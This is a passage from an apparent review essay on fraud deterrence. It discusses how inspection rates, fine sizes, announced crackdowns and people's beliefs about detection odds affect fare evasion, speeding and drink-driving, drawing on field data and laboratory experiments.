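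One exception is lines that had many inspections in the previous month and serve areas with more foreign residents. Wallimann and colleagues suggest that passengers there already expect inspections, so a uniform deters fewer additional people. This is plausible, but their regression shows no clear relationship between earlier inspections and the effect of a uniform.

Records from different operators are also hard to compare, because some operators count everyone without a valid ticket as an evader, while others leave out people they let off with a warning. Barabino, Lai and Olivo (2020), in *Fare evasion in public transport systems*, warn that a low recorded evasion rate can be a sign of weak checking. In one survey of operators, they found that evasion was lower where inspections were more frequent, but they did not find this in other surveys.

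### Sharp thresholds or gradual responses

In the basic model, all users of the same type stop cheating at the same inspection probability. None of the experiments found such a sudden drop in cheating. Each user could still have a sharp threshold, though, because users who gain different amounts from fraud would stop at different probabilities, making the overall response gradual. This could explain the Danish results, where a guaranteed audit had more effect than a 50% chance of one.

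Differences in what people gain from fraud cannot explain the Leipzig results, because every student gained the same 5 points from a theft. The gradual response must have come from differences in what students believed about the risk, from scruples, or from mistakes. The cause affects what an administrator should do, because clearer information about the odds would make responses sharper if the cause is differing beliefs but would do little if it is scruples.

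Zurich's experience suggests that further inspections reduce evasion less when inspection rates are already high, because some people keep evading whatever the risk. Clarke and colleagues mention a passenger in Sydney whom inspectors caught 210 times in a year, and 25 people there who received more than 2,000 fines between them. An administrator who counted such people as strategic users would overestimate the benefit of further inspections.

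The shape of the response at low inspection rates is less clear. Killias and colleagues recommend concentrating checks on critical hours and areas, since deterrence does not rise in proportion to the risk. This is good advice if a few checks deter almost nobody and many checks deter most people. The flat evasion rates in Edmonton are consistent with the first half of this pattern, and the large fall in Zurich is consistent with the second. But combining results from different cities into one curve is guesswork. The Belgian speeding data don't show the shape either, because the police there used only two levels of monitoring. An operator could trace the curve by randomly assigning, say, five inspection rates to its lines.

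### What users know about the odds

In the Danish experiment, the agency told users the inspection probability. Elsewhere, users had to work it out from experience, which takes time. A commuter in Edmonton who made ten trips a week would have been checked about every three weeks in 2005 and about every three months by 2008, and would have needed many months to notice the difference.

Users might instead guess the probability of detection from the size of the fine. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested this with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth about 9 euros, from a donation to the German Red Cross. Before deciding, this person saw the fine but not the probability of detection. The fine ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Another member had chosen the probability from five options between 25% and 85%, paying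 more for a higher one. Anyone caught lost the 1,500 points and paid the fine, so the deterrence threshold ranged from 94% with the lowest fine to 44% with the highest.

Potential offenders earned money for correctly guessing the detection probability at each level of the fine. On average, they guessed about the same probability whatever the fine. When a computer drew the fine at random, the real probability did not depend on the fine either. But when someone in the group chose the fine deliberately, the real probability rose with the fine, and offenders failed to notice this.

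The enforcers' choices do not refute the inspection game, in which higher fines lead to fewer inspections. Unlike Rauhut's inspectors, these enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone and paid for detection only because they wanted to protect the donation. The finding about beliefs is more useful to an administrator. If she raises the fine and also sends out more inspectors, she should announce both, because users who see only the higher fine are unlikely to infer that there are more inspectors.

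Beliefs also matter outside the laboratory. Wallimann and colleagues cite a survey in Flanders by Cools and colleagues, in which people who thought a ticket check was more likely were less likely to evade fares. But people who always pay may simply notice inspectors more. Dušek and Traxler's speed-camera records avoid this problem. In them, drivers reacted strongly to getting a ticket but hardly at all to the size of the fine.

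If users misjudge the odds of inspection, an administrator who brings each location exactly to its deterrence threshold will deter fraud only if they overestimate those odds. Zurich's daytime passengers may have overestimated them, and Edmonton's riders may have too, since evasion there did not rise when checks fell by almost three-quarters.

### Where the fraud goes

Drivers in Rajasthan switched roads to avoid checks, while evening checks in Zurich reduced fare evasion at other times too. This may be partly because the drivers could avoid inspection more easily. A drunk driver can take a side street to the same destination, but a passenger who wants to avoid the checks after 9 p.m. has to travel earlier, which is impractical for an evening out.

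Fraud can also shift to times when there are no inspections. Barabino and colleagues summarise an experiment in Lyon in which Zhixin Dai and colleagues had 279 public-transport passengers play a game about fare-dodging. Long crackdowns reduced cheating while they lasted, but cheating rose as soon as they ended. Random inspections worked better than concentrated ones, and announcing inspections in advance led to more cheating. In Rajasthan, by contrast, accidents stayed lower for weeks after the rotating checkpoints stopped. Drivers may have needed longer to be sure the police had gone.

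These results are evidence against announcing crackdowns, although the Belgian police did so with some success. The Belgian announcements may have worked better because they did not give the radar's exact location, so drivers had to slow down for the whole stretch to be sure of not being caught.

An inspection can even make people less honest in unrelated situations. In *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021) gave public-transport passengers, some of whom had just been through a ticket inspection, a chance to keep money that was not theirs. Those who had met inspectors behaved less honestly, including passengers who had a valid ticket. An operator would miss this effect if it counted only its own fares. The researchers think the inspections may have led passengers to believe that cheating was common.
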